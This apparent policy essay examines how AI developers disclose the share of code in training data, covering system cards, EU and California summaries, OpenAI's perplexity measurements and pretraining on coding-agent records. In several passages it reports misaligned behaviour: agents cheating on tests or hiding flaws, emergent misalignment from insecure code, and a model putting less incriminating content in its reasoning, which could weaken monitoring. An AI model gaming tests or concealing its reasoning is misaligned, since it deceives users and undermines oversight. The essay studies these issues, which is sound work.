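The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that reduces personal information. The rest of the section is about reinforcement learning, and the word "code" doesn't appear. The omission is striking because the model's most prominent new ability involves software. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI places at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new attacks on them without human direction.

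Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5 by source, listing public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The list does not show what the data contains, since a private dataset could hold programs or novels. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for the current model, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences between the card's training summary and those in earlier cards.

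Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, quotes Google as listing "code (various programming languages)" in its pretraining data, alongside web documents, images, audio and video. Google gives no proportions. The index gave it zero points on how it acquires data, because Google wrote only that it used "most of these industry methods" without identifying which. The quoted wording predates Gemini 4 Argon, whose card Google last updated in October 2026 according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, so it may not describe that model's data.

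Of these statements, the overview of the GPT-6 Astra card comes closest to linking pretraining data with safety. OpenAI reports that the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't say there how the composition changed. The change could have been more code, less toxic text, or more writing about well-behaved AI, which had a large effect in the experiments of Tice and colleagues. Because several parts of training changed together, the overall improvement can't show how much the data contributed.

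One test in the overview does concern behaviour during programming. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own use of Codex, its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is useful because models trained on insecure code often misbehave mainly when they are programming. However, it compares two finished models that differ in much besides their pretraining data. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended on reading that reasoning, some of the drop could be because misbehaviour had become harder to detect.

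### What European and Californian law require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a form from the European Commission. A main purpose is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so the form has fields for crawlers, licences and opt-outs, but none for the proportion of each kind of content.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 are both more informative about code than the system cards. These are the entries in which code appears or is likely to:

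| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of text | Source code and technical documentation, among others | Software code, among others |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl, and others that include source code | Common Crawl, and specialised datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Crawled websites | Technical repositories, among others | Open-source software and technical documentation, among others |
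| User data | Interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | Chats and coding sessions, where users allow it or report feedback |
| Synthetic data | May include examples for coding | Text from language models, with no purpose given |
| Total text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Code share | Not given | Not given |

The summaries confirm that both models trained on code, but they barely narrow down how much of the training data was code. For text, the form has three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. A developer with just over 10 trillion tokens in total would tick the same box whether code made up 1 percent of them (100 billion tokens) or 50 percent (5 trillion).

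The form sorts data by origin, so a developer could report an amount for every field and still leave the share of code unclear. A program on GitHub could count as part of a public dataset or as crawled content. The same program counts as synthetic data if a model wrote it, and as user data if it came from a Codex session.

The form also combines all stages of training. Anthropic's description of its text data includes prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning. OpenAI collected some data as late as August 6, 2026, four weeks before GPT-6 Astra went on the European market, and probably used it in the later stages. An entry such as "examples for coding" could therefore refer to pretraining, fine-tuning or both, which is a serious gap for anyone studying what code in pretraining does.

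The field for the most relevant domain names might have shown how prominent GitHub was among the crawled sites, but OpenAI and Anthropic both entered kinds of site instead. OpenAI's examples included academic and patent repositories. Anthropic added that its sites included top-level domains such as .com, .org and .net, which cover much of the internet.

Neither summary is for the company's latest model. OpenAI's September summary covers GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". That may include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) described in November, but the summary doesn't define "model lifecycle". Anthropic's summary dates from July 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2.

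California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets online. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data points and their number (a general range is enough). Developers must also state whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed any of it, how they cleaned it, when it was collected, and whether they used synthetic data.

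The law has no separate requirement for code. A developer can name source code as one type of data point without giving its proportion. "Data point" is also a loose unit that could mean a file, a repository or a token, and the count would differ by orders of magnitude depending on which one the developer used.

Either government could close much of this gap by adding one row to a form. Developers would report the percentage of pretraining tokens that come from code, in ranges such as 5 to 10 percent, and state in a sentence what they count as code. They would probably object that the mixture is a trade secret, but that objection is weaker for a range than for an exact recipe, and several developers of open models have published exact numbers.

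### How well OpenAI's models predict code

In November 2026, OpenAI released measurements that involve code but concern a different question. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text and use the results to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's measurements shows competitors more clearly where the company stands.

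The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, explain that OpenAI tested the base models on a fixed dataset from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. The measure is log-perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

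where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero.

Suppose a program contains a loop over a list of prices, and the next three tokens are `total`, `+=` and `price`. A model might give them these probabilities:

| Correct token | Probability | −ln of the probability |
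|---|---|---|
| `total` | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| `+=` | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| `price` | 0.9 | 0.105 |

The last column sums to 2.408, and dividing by three gives a log-perplexity of 0.80. Most of this comes from the first token, because the loop could have begun in many ways. Once `total` and `+=` are in place, `price` is easy to guess. If a better model raised the probability of `total` from 0.2 to 0.3 and left the others unchanged, the log-perplexity would fall to 0.67.

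Perplexity itself is e raised to this number. For the first model it is about 2.2, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures, from which the last two columns follow:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
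|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The "typical" probability is a geometric mean, the probability that would give the same score if every token had it. Small per-token differences compound over a passage. A gap of 0.15 per token, as between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, adds up to 15 over 100 tokens, so the better model gives a typical 100-token stretch of code a probability about three million (e¹⁵) times as high.

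Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets the measurements as evidence that pretraining is still improving. He would like to see them plotted against the amount of computation, and suggests that some future gains may come from unglamorous work "like figuring out how much code to put in the training mix".

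OpenAI's chart can't show whether that has already happened. More code in training should lower log-perplexity on code, but so should a larger model, longer training, cleaner data or a better architecture. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens with 10 percent code and one trained on 8 trillion with 25 percent code both get 2 trillion tokens of code, so they could easily have the same score despite their different code shares.

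The choice of dataset adds another uncertainty. One company's code has its own conventions and libraries, so a model could get better at predicting it by training on similar code, even if code made up no more of its training data overall. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the held-out files, later models trained on text from those models might also predict those files better.

A second chart, for held-out prose, would narrow down the explanations, though it would not show the share of code in the training data. If log-perplexity had fallen much faster on code than on prose since February 2026, a shift in the data towards code would become more likely. If both had fallen together, a general improvement in training would be the simpler explanation.

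Some evidence from open models suggests that code and prose lead to similar conclusions when perplexity is used to measure general progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined the objection to Pachocki's approach that later training can make models more capable even if their base models predict text no better. He estimated that open reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best open models did (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). The estimate changed little whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data.

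Ivanov describes OpenAI's proposal as a way to pace AI development by capping perplexity, which means stopping developers from training base models that predict text too well. If his estimate applied to commercial models, which he considers far from certain, such a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

A developer could also get around a cap that relied on code alone by leaving code out of pretraining and teaching the model to program in a later stage. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, removing standalone programs hurt programming but not, on average, mathematics. Measuring several kinds of text would make a cap harder to evade, and knowing the code share as well would help regulators interpret the results.

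### Records of coding agents

The European summaries show that "code" now includes much more than the files programmers upload to GitHub. OpenAI used its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic data, and also uses specialised models that may write coding examples. OpenAI and Anthropic both train on some users' sessions with coding tools, and Anthropic may add data from its employees' use of unreleased models.

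The record of a coding agent's session typically starts with a request in English, such as a bug report. The agent then searches the files, reads some of them, edits a few lines and runs the tests. The record includes the output of each step, so, like an execution trace, it shows some of what a program does when it runs. It also includes mistakes and corrections that don't appear in the finished program.

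In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) tested what a model can learn from such records alone. The training data held 1,756,559 sessions from 21 sources, produced with five agent programs including Claude Code and OpenHands, plus some records of general tool use. It totaled about 65 billion tokens, or roughly 37,000 per session. Chai trained the models from random parameters in one pass over the data.

The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of the problem and has to fix the code, and automated tests decide whether it succeeded. Each model had one try per problem and up to 100 steps. These are the numbers of problems solved, out of 91, at three of the four sizes (which leave out the parameters for the vocabulary):

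| Size | Standard recipe | Improved recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 23 million parameters | 0 | 3 |
| 340 million | 15 | 23 |
| 905 million | 25 | 34 |

One of the bugs the smallest model fixed was in xarray, a Python library for scientific data. When a user merged two datasets, the result shared its descriptive attributes with the first one, so editing the result's attributes also changed the original's. The model fixed this in 25 steps, though the solution, returning a copy, was already proposed in the bug report.

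The score of 34 out of 91 overstates how well the largest model would do on the full benchmark. The 91 problems are an easier subset, chosen because at least three other small models had already solved each one. Thirty-four problems are 7 percent of the 484 that Chai could grade. Chai removed the benchmark's problem descriptions and official fixes from the training data, but for 31 of the 484 problems, the fix still partly overlapped with the training material. Both recipes used the same sessions, so the improvement between the columns comes from changes in the model and the training method.

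The result is still notable for models this small, and it shows that general pretraining is not strictly necessary to fix some real bugs. Chai used no teacher model during training, but the models still got some general knowledge indirectly from the recorded sessions. The sessions contain English instructions and explanations, and the agents that produced them ran on language models that had presumably had extensive general pretraining.

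Chai's main results measure only programming, so they provide no evidence that agent records improve reasoning outside it. In the main comparison, he also did not train a model on an equal amount of ordinary source code or prose. A useful next experiment would replace part of a normal code share with agent records, keep everything else the same, and test mathematics and everyday knowledge as well as bug fixing.

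The experiment also shows why perplexity on this kind of data must be measured carefully. In earlier work, Chai found that perplexity over whole agent records ranked models in the wrong order on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, because the records included the computer's output. When he counted only the commands that the agent wrote, the order was right. For *SWE-PreTrain* he therefore scored only what the agent passed to its tools, and he measured perplexity per byte instead of per token so that he could compare models with different vocabularies. Developers who want to compare perplexity with one another, as Pachocki proposes, would have to agree on which text to score and which unit to use.

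Agent records may matter more for safety than ordinary code. Unlike a file on GitHub, an agent record is a reply to a user. If the agent cheats on the tests or hides a flaw, the record closely resembles the fine-tuning examples that caused emergent misalignment. A developer can filter out sessions with obvious cheating, but keeping only sessions that pass the tests is not enough, because an agent can often pass them by cheating. Neither company's European summary describes a filter for cheating, though the form has no field for one.
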